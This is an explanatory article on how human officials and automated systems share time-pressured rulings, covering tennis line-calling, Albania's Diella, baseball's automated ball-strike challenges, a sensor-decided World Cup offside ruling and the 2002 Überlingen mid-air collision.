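# Human and AI officials deciding together under time pressure: how coordination fails and what reduces the failures

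## What it means for a person and a machine to share an official's decision

An official is a person whose office gives them the power to make rulings that bind others. Tennis umpires, air traffic controllers, emergency dispatchers and the officers who assign aircraft to targets are all officials. Machines now make or shape some of the rulings in their fields, often with only seconds to decide. Research on this arrangement comes from those fields and from two older bodies of work, on how human teams function and on how people supervise automation.

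Tennis shows the simplest form of this arrangement. Wimbledon, like most large professional tournaments, no longer uses human line judges. Cameras film the ball from several angles, and software combines the pictures to compute the ball's path and where it landed. If the computed mark is wholly outside the line, a recorded voice calls "out" within a fraction of a second and the rally stops. The chair umpire still announces the score, rules on double bounces and the players' conduct, and takes over the line calls if the system fails. She cannot overrule the system while it is working, although she could overrule the line judges it replaced.

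That "out" is a ruling, a decision that takes effect at once for the people it concerns. The system that produces it is an AI official: an automated system whose output is a binding ruling or order, or is treated as one in practice, whatever the system's title. "AI" is a generous term here, because a line-calling system is essentially a measuring system that applies a fixed rule and does not learn from one match to the next. The umpire would be in much the same position beside a learned system, because her position depends on who has the authority and how long she has to check. But a measuring device is usually wrong by a few millimetres, whereas a learned system can be wrong in ways that nobody tested for. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies, lists unrepresentative training data and trouble with unfamiliar inputs among the main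 limits on such systems.

### Informing, recommending and ruling

A machine can inform people, recommend a decision, or make the decision itself. Line-calling technology in tennis began as a television graphic that informed viewers but had no effect on the match. From 2006, players at the US Open could challenge a line judge's call, and the computed mark settled the matter. The technology now makes the initial call. Recommending falls between informing and ruling. For example, software that monitors an emergency call can alert the dispatcher that the patient may be in cardiac arrest, but the dispatcher decides how to respond.

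These are formal positions, and practice can depart from them. Suppose an air-defence operator must approve each launch, has ten seconds to do so, and sees only the machine's classification of the target. The machine formally only recommends, but the operator has no grounds to refuse, so the recommendation works as a ruling. The opposite happens with an alarm that sounds falsely several times a shift. Staff are required to obey it, but they come to treat it as background information.

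*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies study of joint work between military personnel and AI systems, sets out five conditions for meaningful human control that a NATO working group drew up. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and change its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of its surroundings. The imaginary operator has the first two and lacks most of the rest. The rate at which officials agree with a machine is a poorer guide to whether they have control. Someone who accepts 99 outputs in 100 may be checking every one if the machine is good. The better test is whether she could have caught a wrong output in the time she had.

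### Diella, a title without rulings

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), the system would "manage and award" every public tender. A system that did this would make decisions that bind the bidders, so it would be an AI official under any reading of the definition.

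Albanian media describe much more modest work. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that Diella helps people find services on e-Albania, the state's online portal, and fill in the forms, with 19 services available by voice command. The news article *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* cites government figures from a video of the avatar, which credit Diella with more than 3 million interactions and help in issuing over 160,000 electronically sealed documents. The same video presents procurement as a reform to which the system is meant to contribute. Helping citizens obtain sealed documents is valuable clerical work, but nothing in those figures indicates that the system decided a contested claim.

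Rama has also narrowed the promise himself. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes him as denying that the government delegates final decisions to Diella, whose job is to process data and supply answers quickly. When he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he said that anyone with concerns could check the tender process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he called this "contrary to what was said at the beginning", when the government first proposed the idea.

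*Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. A year after Diella's appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) found that the system's role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development. By then, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over alleged bid-rigging. None of these reports describes a tender that Diella awarded.

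Diella's title is disputed. DW, the German broadcaster, says Diella is officially a cabinet minister. But when journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the appointment violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, and ABC Color mentions a challenge before the Constitutional Court. On the evidence to September 2026, Diella is not an AI official, because it has no known rulings. The line-calling system makes hundreds of rulings in an afternoon without having a title. If Albania does let Diella award contracts, Diella will become an AI official because of how its decisions affect bidders, however the Constitutional Court rules on its title.

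### Time budgets

Most of the rulings that matter here are made faster than public tenders, which take weeks. The useful measure is the time budget, the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when a ruling can still help. The situation sets this budget. A faster computer uses less of it but does not extend it, whereas a better sensor can extend it by picking up a usable sign earlier.

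| Setting | From the first sign to the last useful moment | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Sport (tennis line call) | From the bounce to the opponent's next stroke | Under a second |
| Collision avoidance in the air | From the cockpit system's first traffic warning to the closest point of approach | About 20 to 50 seconds, with 15 to 35 left when it orders a climb or descent |
| Emergency dispatch (cardiac arrest) | From the caller's first description to the first chest compressions | A few minutes, each of which lowers the chance of survival |
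| Military battle management (matching aircraft and weapons to threats) | From detection to the last point at which an order can affect the outcome | Seconds against a close missile, minutes or more against a distant or slow target |

In the time available, a person or machine must notice the problem, understand it, decide, and tell the people concerned, who then need time to act. Under aviation procedures, a pilot should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds of the cockpit system's order. The system calculates its orders from the radio replies of other aircraft. Like line-calling in tennis, it follows fixed rules and does not learn. A tennis umpire has almost no time to decide. The next stroke has happened by the time she has formed her own view, so the sport had to give the first call to either the person or the machine.

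Most writers on the subject accept that humans should have final authority, but this principle is harder to apply when there is little time to decide. Wang and colleagues hold that humans must keep ultimate authority in fields such as aviation and healthcare. The National Academies study likewise reports general agreement that the human should be in charge of the team, but it also grants that an AI system may sometimes have to carry out the action itself because time is too short, for example in cybersecurity. These positions are compatible only if "authority" includes deciding beforehand what the machine may do. US defence policy on autonomous weapons takes roughly this line, requiring appropriate human judgement over the use of force but not real-time control.

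### What each partner expects of the other

A mental model is one partner's working picture of what the other can do, is doing and will do next. The idea is common in research on human teams, which has included field studies of military teams since the 1950s. The National Academies explain that when team members' models overlap, each can anticipate what the others will need without asking.

Common ground is what both partners know, and know that the other knows, about the situation and the decision so far. The psychologist Herbert Clark developed the idea in his work on conversation, and teamwork researchers later adopted it. Two air traffic controllers handing over an aircraft build common ground when one reads back what the other has just told him. For a machine, "know" can only mean that the system holds the information and that its next output depends on it. By that standard, a line-calling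 system shares very little common ground with the umpire, because its next call will be the same whether or not she heard the last one.

Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong. The concept comes from research on automation, which found that people who supervise a dependable system gradually stop watching it. The National Academies cite the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while everything works but also makes people more dependent on it, so results fall further when something fails.

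Underreliance, the opposite error, is rejecting or ignoring the machine when it is right. The automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called it "disuse" in 1997 and linked it to systems that raise too many false alarms. It may be one reason why alerts from a machine-learning system did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests in a Copenhagen trial. Both errors are defined by who was right, but an official with only seconds to decide can see only whether she and the machine agree.

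### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether a machine should be called a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long worked on interface design, argues that it should not. As the National Academies present his argument, "teammate" implies a partner that understands and helps as a person would. Designers cannot build such a partner, so people who expect one will be misled. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

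The committee concedes part of this, having judged in 2022 that AI systems fell substantially short of what makes an effective teammate. But it argues that interdependence is what makes a team. A soldier relies on a map, but the map has no task that depends on what the soldier does next, so the two need no coordination. Once a system acts with some independence towards a common goal, coordination becomes a distinct problem, which grows as the system becomes more capable. The committee notes that armed forces have long worked with animals, and denies that calling a person and a machine a team makes them equal in authority or responsibility. Researchers make a similar distinction. Wang and colleagues searched some 6,000 papers and kept only studies in which people worked with a fairly autonomous agent towards a shared goal, excluding those in which people merely used an AI-supported tool.

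For shared rulings, the committee is more convincing than Shneiderman about what to study. A line-calling system issues its calls unprompted and the umpire has to fit her work around them, so she isn't using it as she would a tool. Shneiderman's argument is stronger, however, on what to tell people. An umpire could expect a human line judge who had lost sight of the ball to signal it, but at Wimbledon in 2025 the umpire got no signal that part of the system was off. Diella, with a face, a costume and a seat in the cabinet, is nearly a pure example of the misleading image he has in mind. Both points matter more with systems that converse fluently, since they can coordinate more and also seem to understand more than they do.

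### Why later review is a different task

Much of the public debate about automated decisions concerns review, in which a person checks the machine's decision and corrects any errors. Review works when a correction can still reach the people affected. An agency that wrongly stopped a benefit, for example, can restore it and pay the arrears. Rama now promises losing bidders manual checks of this kind, which are possible because a tender leaves time for them.

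A shared ruling takes effect before anyone can correct it. If an automated voice calls "out" on a ball that was in, the players stop. The umpire can order them to replay the point, but she cannot restore the winning position that one of them held. Even a replay is impossible once an aircraft has descended into another's path or a missile has left its launcher. A later review can still find the cause and lead to changes in the system before the next case. But any protection against a wrong ruling in the current case must be in place before the time budget starts to run, including a settled rule for whose order stands.

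## Ways of dividing the authority to decide

People can't settle whose order stands until they know which parts of the decision belong to the person and which to the machine. Engineers usually describe this split with levels of automation, a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. The best-known version comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

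In the wording now usually cited, the scale of automation has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 the person has no part. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for an official with seconds to decide, because if she doesn't respond in time, the computer does nothing at level 5 but carries out its suggestion at level 6.

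A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of a task the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigns a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that monitors emergency calls is highly automated for the first two but leaves the choice and the action to the dispatcher. A tennis line-calling system is near the top of the scale for all four.

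How well people cope when a machine fails depends partly on which functions it had taken over. The National Academies committee reviewed a long series of simulation experiments and judged that people are least likely to lose track of a situation when the machine helps them understand it, and most likely to when the machine runs a whole function, from data to action. Intermediate levels of automation preserve more awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough for the person to recover well.

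The scale has had critics for decades. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, among others, objected that it treats people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task stayed the same when a designer moved it from one to the other. Mica Endsley and David Kaber replied that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change during the work. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

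A more serious gap for shared rulings is that the scale covers little of what the partners must tell each other. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the machine reports to the person, but only after it has acted. Suppose two dispatch systems both offer a single suggestion, which puts them at level 4. One displays the caller's words that triggered the alert, and the other turns on a red light. The dispatcher can check the words in a few seconds but can only obey or ignore the light. The scale also leaves out what the person must tell the machine and any sign that the machine is still working.

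### Five arrangements

For rulings, it is more useful to ask who rules first and who can override the other's ruling, replacing it with their own. Five arrangements cover most real cases.

| Arrangement | Example | Who rules first | Who can override | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises and the human rules | Cardiac-arrest alerts in emergency dispatch | The dispatcher | A supervisor, if anyone; the machine cannot | The dispatcher ignores a correct alert or follows a wrong one |
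| The machine rules and the human is the backup | Line calls in tennis | The line-calling system | The umpire, but only once the system has failed | The umpire does not notice the failure in time |
| The human rules and the machine decides appeals | Balls and strikes in baseball | The plate umpire | The system, if a player appeals | A wrong call stands because nobody appeals |
| The machine's order outranks the human's | Collision avoidance in the air | Usually the controller | The cockpit system | A pilot obeys the controller, or the machine is wrong and nobody can stop it |
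| The machine settles facts and the human settles judgement | Offside in football, with a sensor in the ball | The officials on the field | The referee, using the machine's evidence | The ruling depends on both, and the measured part crowds out the rest |

Legal duties of human oversight are easiest to meet when the machine only advises, because a person makes every decision. But this is slower, because the dispatcher has to take in the alert, compare it with what she is hearing and decide which to trust while the patient goes without treatment.

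Having the machine rule first saves time but gives the human a harder job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that as systems become more automated, the person's contribution matters more when the automation fails, but the person has had less practice. The National Academies committee says that better displays help only once the person is looking at them, and it expects the human backup's attention to be elsewhere during normal operation. An umpire with no line calls to make is watching the players and may get no sign that the line-calling system has failed, as happened at Wimbledon in 2025.

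Some situations leave no time for a backup. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system orders a climb or descent, the pilot must follow the order even if an air traffic controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is a precedence rule, which determines in advance whose order stands when a human and a machine disagree. It protects people only if everyone concerned knows it and follows it. One of the two crews did not do so before the collision over Überlingen in 2002.

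The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over a fighter's flight controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies report that the system has been credited with saving several lives but may also make pilots complacent. Studies generally find that people perform better and are happier when they choose when to hand a task to the machine, though there is little research on this. But an operator may be too busy to make that choice, and a pilot seconds from hitting the ground has no attention to spare for it.

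### Baseball's challenge system

Appealing a decision to a machine requires a pause, and baseball has one after nearly every pitch. When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over the plate. He calls a strike if it did and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give him first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball, the top North American league, began letting players appeal these calls to the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS).

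Only the batter, the pitcher or the catcher may challenge a call. The player does so by immediately tapping his cap or helmet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, on the league's own statistics site, gives the other rules. Managers, coaches and other players may not take part. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning. Nobody may challenge while a position player is filling in as pitcher.

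The system compares the measured path of the ball with a box 17 inches wide, the width of the plate. The top of the box is at 53.5% of the batter's height without shoes, and the bottom is at 27%. For a batter six feet tall, the box runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The system checks the ball's position over the middle of the plate, so a pitch that is within the box's limits at the front of the plate but drops below them before the middle is a ball. The league replaced the umpires' traditional zone, which depended on the batter's stance, with one it could compute from a single measurement of each player.

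Like the tennis system, ABS applies a fixed rule and does not learn from one game to the next. It works well for appeals because it measures the pitch far more precisely than an umpire can. A learned system that judged a patient's symptoms would offer a second opinion rather than a measurement, so letting it overturn a clinician's judgment would require separate evidence that it is right more often.

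Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* gave detailed mid-season figures, which are close to the totals for the whole regular season in KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

| | Mid-season | Full regular season |
|---|---|---|
| All challenges | 2,373 of 4,452 overturned (53.3%) | 5,686 of 10,557 overturned (54%) |
| By catchers | 59.4% overturned | 59% overturned |
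| By batters | 47.4% overturned | 49% overturned |
| By pitchers | 34.8% overturned | 40% overturned |

Pitchers made only 182 of the challenges. (The Los Angeles Times credits catchers with 5,792, but that number must include the pitchers' 182, since it and the batters' 4,765 add up to the total.) The catcher crouches behind the plate with much the same view as the umpire, while the batter stands to one side and the pitcher is still moving when the ball arrives. Several managers told their pitchers before the season never to challenge.

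### What the overturn rate measures

The 54% covers only the pitches that players chose to contest, and players contest a call when they think the umpire has missed it. They let thousands of obvious calls pass, so the figure doesn't mean that umpires get about half of all their calls wrong.

CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found three weeks into the season that players had challenged one ball-strike call in every 39, or about four a game, which implies roughly 158 ball-strike calls a game. The system reversed 54% of the challenged calls, or about two a game. That overturn rate would be the same whether the umpire got every other call right, making him wrong on 1.4% of his calls, or also missed eight that nobody challenged, making him wrong on just over 6%.

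Many wrong calls go unchallenged. Baseball Savant estimates that the average catcher gained only 40% of the runs he could have gained by challenging wrong calls. The early-season error rate is therefore at least 1.4%, but the challenge figures can't show how much higher it is. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), an article on the league's website, draws the opposite conclusion from the popular one. In 2025, Triple-A, the top minor league, had 9,432 challenges on just over 861,000 pitches, and about half succeeded. The article argues that umpires must be very good if players who can pick their moments are right only half the time. That is a sound reply to the naive reading, but it doesn't provide an error rate either.

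The rate also falls when players are more willing to gamble. Over the full season, they won 61% of challenges in the first three innings but 40% in the ninth, normally the last. An unused challenge is worthless once the game ends, so players challenge calls they are less sure about. The count of balls and strikes has a similar effect. At mid-season, players had won 58.9% of challenges to the first pitch of a turn at bat, but 38.3% when the call could produce either a strikeout or a walk.

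This makes the figure a poor way to rank umpires. Among those with more than 100 challenges, Andy Fletcher had 66.1% overturned and Jansen Visconti 42.2%. Some of that gap may reflect skill, but a careful group of challengers would raise any umpire's rate. Players probably did improve with practice. Challenges per game rose from 3.76 in March to 4.61 in September, and the success rate rose slightly, whereas it would have fallen if players had only become less choosy. In the playoffs, batters had more success than in the regular season and teams challenged more often, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

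Correction depends on the player whom the error hurts, who has about a second to spot the mistake and decide whether it is worth a challenge. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without challenging a call. The Dodgers' manager barred the outfielder Andy Pages from challenging after too many of his challenges failed. Cincinnati gained an estimated 16.8 runs from challenges, the most of any team, while Cleveland lost 13.4. Teams that are better at challenging get more accurate rulings, which is strange for a system meant to make the rulings fair.

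Baseball also has an older appeal system, in which human officials review video of plays such as a runner reaching a base. The original call stands unless the video gives clear and convincing evidence against it, and 28.4% of team challenges in 2026 ended with the call standing under this rule. ABS has no such rule, and reverses a call that was wrong by less than a tenth of an inch as readily as one that was wrong by six inches. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said that umpires dislike being overturned by such small margins. The video rule gives some weight to the first official's judgement, whereas ABS gives it none. Giving it none is defensible when the instrument is precise, but would be much less so if the machine's errors were as large as the disagreements it had to settle.

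### The disallowed Croatian goal

Football divides authority over a single ruling according to subject. On 2 July 2026, Croatia trailed Portugal 2–1 in the 103rd minute of a first-knockout-round match at the men's World Cup in Toronto. Ivan Perišić crossed the ball towards his teammate Igor Matanović, who tried to head it on. It came off the Portuguese defender Renato Veiga and reached Mario Pašalić, who passed it to Joško Gvardiol, and Gvardiol scored. The referee, Espen Eskås, at first gave the goal.

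Broadly, a football player is in an offside position if he is nearer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent when a teammate last touches the ball. Pašalić was onside when Perišić crossed, but offside by the time the ball passed Matanović's head. Kaushik (2026), in *Why VAR ruled out Croatia's equaliser; football's offside rule explained*, reports that the video assistant referee (VAR), an official who watches replays away from the field, therefore opened a review of whether Matanović had touched the ball.

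Television replays did not show a touch, but the ball had a motion sensor inside it. The sensor sends a signal 500 times a second to receivers around the stadium, an Adidas manager explains in Fox Sports' *Why VAR Denied Croatia's Late Equalizer In Portugal World Cup Win* (2026). Its trace spiked as the ball passed Matanović. Eskås went to the monitor beside the field and then announced over the loudspeakers that "Croatia player number 20 touched the ball", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Croatia vs. Portugal* (2026). He disallowed the goal, and Croatia were out. FIFA, the sport's governing body, said the sensor data had "proven" contact, in a statement reproduced in Goal's *FIFA defend VAR decision to disallow Croatia's stoppage time equaliser*. The press inferred that the contact was with Matanović's hair.

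The touch alone did not settle the ruling. Veiga had touched the ball too, and if he had played it deliberately, Pašalić would have been free to receive it. A sensor can register that a defender made contact, but not whether he meant to. Church (2026), in *How the new World Cup ball helped knock Croatia out*, explains that Veiga's touch did not count because it was not deliberate. The decision on the goal therefore depended on both the sensor data and the officials' judgement of Veiga's intention. Eskås had little independent say over what the sensor data showed, because he could see the spike on the graph but had no replay to check it against.

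Evidence collected for a question of fact can also distort a judgement. At the same tournament, the American forward Folarin Balogun received a red card after a slow-motion replay made his challenge look like a different kind of blow, according to Big Technology's *Automation Makes The World Cup Worse*. The protocol allows slow motion to find the point of contact, but officials should generally judge the force of a foul at normal speed. Separating fact from judgement therefore requires rules about what each official sees, as well as about who decides.

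### For and against such precision

The Croatian ruling can be defended because it was correct under the law as written, and Portugal had as much right to a correct ruling as Croatia did. Without it, a goal that broke the rules would have sent the match into extra time. Portugal's manager, Roberto Martínez, stressed that the decision was "not a subjective opinion". The sensor works the same way for both sides and is as sensitive in the 103rd minute as in the first. Church thinks officials at earlier World Cups would probably have given the goal, although the 2022 tournament also used a ball with a sensor.

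Croatia's manager, Zlatko Dalić, complained that video review "kills the emotion" of the game, and many spectators agree with him. That loss matters, since people watch football for moments like Gvardiol's goal, but a review with ordinary cameras would have spoiled the moment just as much. A reader commenting on the Big Technology article raised a better objection. The offside rule was written for human eyes at match speed, so enforcing it on a contact that the players themselves may not have felt changes the rule as well as making it more accurate. A faint brush of the head gave Croatia no advantage of the kind the rule exists to prevent. Another reader correctly replied that the article contained no data showing that automation had made the tournament worse.

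*VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*, a CNA article by three academics, points out that millimetre rulings assume error-free measurements. FIFA's statement gives no error rate for the sensor. The sensor sends 500 signals a second, so a cross travelling at 20 metres a second moves four centimetres between readings. The officials also have to match the spike in the signal with camera images to establish who touched the ball. These limits don't make the ruling doubtful, but "proven" is a strong word for a conclusion inferred from a sensor and cameras.

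The objection about the changed rule is the strongest, but measuring is still useful because if a touch matters, it is better to know whether it happened. The law counts any touch, however slight. For more than a century this did no harm, because officials could act only on touches they could see or hear. The sensor removed that tolerance. Football's lawmakers could restore it, for example by requiring that a touch visibly change the ball's path, though someone would then have to judge what counts as visible. Baseball faced the same choice when it automated the strike zone, and it redefined the zone in terms a machine could measure before letting the machine overturn umpires' calls.

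## When the two give opposite orders: the Überlingen collision

In baseball, the machine's verdict comes after the umpire's call, so the players always know which one counts. An airline crew can get two opposite orders at almost the same moment. On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller ordered a Russian crew over southern Germany to descend, and seconds later a computer in their cockpit ordered them to climb. They descended into the path of a cargo aircraft whose crew were also descending, on their own computer's order. The two aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

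### How TCAS works

The computer was part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to queries. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, finds its direction with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. It uses no equipment on the ground, so it still works when air traffic control fails.

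Every second, the system divides the distance between the two aircraft by their closing speed to get the time left until they are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic alert ("traffic, traffic") when about 48 seconds remain, if the aircraft are also too close in altitude. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not yet manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the pilot should then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report on the collision, states that the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots when the advisories came. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 36 seconds, which matches the time that passed before they collided.

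When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Each crew hears only its own order, which is safe only if the other crew obeys theirs. The orders are called "advisories", but pilots must now follow them. TCAS applies fixed rules to measured values and does not learn.

### The last fifty seconds

The Russian aircraft, a Tupolev 154, was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 with two pilots, carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. The control centre in Zurich, which handles that part of German airspace, was responsible for both. In the Tupolev, the commander was flying from the left seat. An instructor in the right seat was in charge and worked the radio, and a copilot with no duties on this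 flight sat behind them.

The times below come from the BFU and from *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. They are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert | |
| 21:34:49 | | | The controller starts to order the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:54 | The instructor calls for a descent | | |
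| 21:34:56 | The commander starts down; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent | The controller finishes his order |
| 21:34:58 | | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down | |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot objects: "It says 'climb'" | | |
| 21:35:00 | | | An audible conflict warning goes off, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | | | The controller repeats his order |
| 21:35:05 | The commander steepens the descent | | |
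| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a steeper descent | |
| 21:35:13 | | | The controller places the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" | The controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a steeper climb | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller ordered the Tupolev crew to descend seven seconds before TCAS ordered a climb. When the TCAS order came, the commander was already pushing the nose down on the instructor's command, so obeying it would have meant reversing a manoeuvre he had just begun. When the copilot objected, the instructor answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller then repeated his order because nobody had acknowledged the first one, and that ended the discussion. The BFU concluded that the copilot was apparently the only one who understood what the TCAS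 advisory meant.

The two aircraft then descended together. TCAS recorded their altitudes in steps of 128 feet, and the recorded altitudes never differed by more than one step up to the impact. Either order could have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran simulations for the investigators and found that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's order was late, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

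The coordination between the two TCAS units made things worse once the Tupolev's crew was not following its unit's orders. The Boeing's unit ordered a descent because the Tupolev's had ordered a climb. When the vertical distance between the aircraft did not grow, the units ordered a faster descent and a faster climb, and the Boeing's crew obeyed. The software on both aircraft could reverse an order in some situations, but its rules did not trigger a reversal in this one.

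### What the controller could not see

To keep the required 1,000 feet between the aircraft, the controller would have had to give his instruction by 21:33:49, a minute before he did. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 in a lounge beyond calling distance. Night shifts had worked this way for years, and management knew and tolerated it. The remaining controller did the work of two controllers and a supervisor, with an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. He had to monitor two screens and two radio frequencies, and he kept turning to the second screen to handle a delayed Airbus on its way to Friedrichshafen.

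Technicians were also changing the centre's computer systems that night. They had switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup had a fault, so all seven of the controller's calls to Friedrichshafen failed. The work also disabled the visual conflict warning, which would normally have appeared on his screen well before the aircraft came too close. The controllers had not read the written instructions for the work, which in any case did not mention that the warning would be missing.

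In Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, a similar warning went off just over two minutes before the collision. Controllers there tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The main telephone system was working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told the Zurich controller, and the last calls went unanswered.

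The controller knew even less about what TCAS was doing. The equipment could send its advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated that link. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so at most two or three updates could have shown the Boeing's descent. The Boeing crew's radio call came 13 seconds before the collision, when, according to the FAA, he was busy with the Airbus. Under international procedures, controllers had to separate traffic as if TCAS did not exist.

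### Three sets of reasonable decisions

The Tupolev's flight manual called the correct execution of controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding collisions. It called TCAS "an additional instrument" and listed its advisories under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". But it also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory, so the crew broke one part of the manual by following another. Their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and the BFU found that neither pilot had ever acted on a real advisory, whereas here a controller with radar was giving them instructions and twice told them to hurry.

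The Boeing's crew followed their airline's manual, which drew on clear American guidance to obey an advisory at once. They shared a radio frequency with the Tupolev and could have heard the controller order it down. Russia argued in its statement on the report that this gave them a real chance to avoid the collision. Using that chance would have been hard, because the controller's first order ended in the same second that their own advisory began, and the copilot was on his way back from the lavatory. A crew that drops its advisory because it expects the other crew to disobey will also collide if the other crew then decides to obey.

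The controller's order was an ordinary one. His flight records already showed the Tupolev descending to 35,000 feet later on its route, and TCAS had not yet issued a resolution advisory when he began to speak. But this justifies only his actions in the last fifty seconds. The Tupolev's crew had reported to him at the Boeing's altitude more than four and a half minutes before the order, when the two aircraft were still some 64 nautical miles apart. The BFU names his late order and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as the two immediate causes. The underlying causes it lists are contradictory rules on TCAS and a management that let one man work alone. A Swiss court later convicted four managers.

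### The Japanese near miss

Much the same thing had happened seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Tokyo meant to order a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend, but used the flight number of one of the airline's Boeing 747s, which was climbing towards the DC-10's altitude. The 747's crew began to descend. Their TCAS then ordered a climb, but they kept following the controller's order, while the DC-10 descended on the order of its own TCAS. The pilots could see each other's planes in daylight, and the 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, passing within about 135 metres. The dive injured around 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

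The Tupolev's crew did not have that last resort. They could see the Boeing's lights, but at night and at that height they had no reference point for judging its altitude or path.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, received no formal request to act until after the Überlingen collision, so the dates do not suggest that it ignored a warning. Most of the time between the near miss and the collision was taken up by the Japanese investigation. The FAA notes that Japan's investigators had been preparing their recommendations to ICAO for months but issued them a few weeks after Überlingen. Still, the near miss was public, so ICAO could have acted without being asked. Germany asked ICAO on 1 October 2002 to give advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO's air navigation commission proposed stronger rules that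 month, its council adopted them on 13 March 2003, and they took effect on 27 November 2003.

### The rule and the engineering that followed

Parts of the rule existed before the collision. German aviation guidance advised pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, and a European training leaflet from 1998 recommended following TCAS when a controller's order conflicted with it. ICAO's procedures, however, left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide required pilots to follow an advisory but also described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The FAA traces much of the confusion to that word. One airline took it to mean that the controller's orders came first, but the designers meant that TCAS was the last line of defence when the controller had failed.

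The current rule gives the advisory precedence over the controller's order and forbids pilots ever to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. According to a passage of the German report quoted by FlightGlobal, following the advisory may require a crew to depart from other binding rules until the danger has passed.

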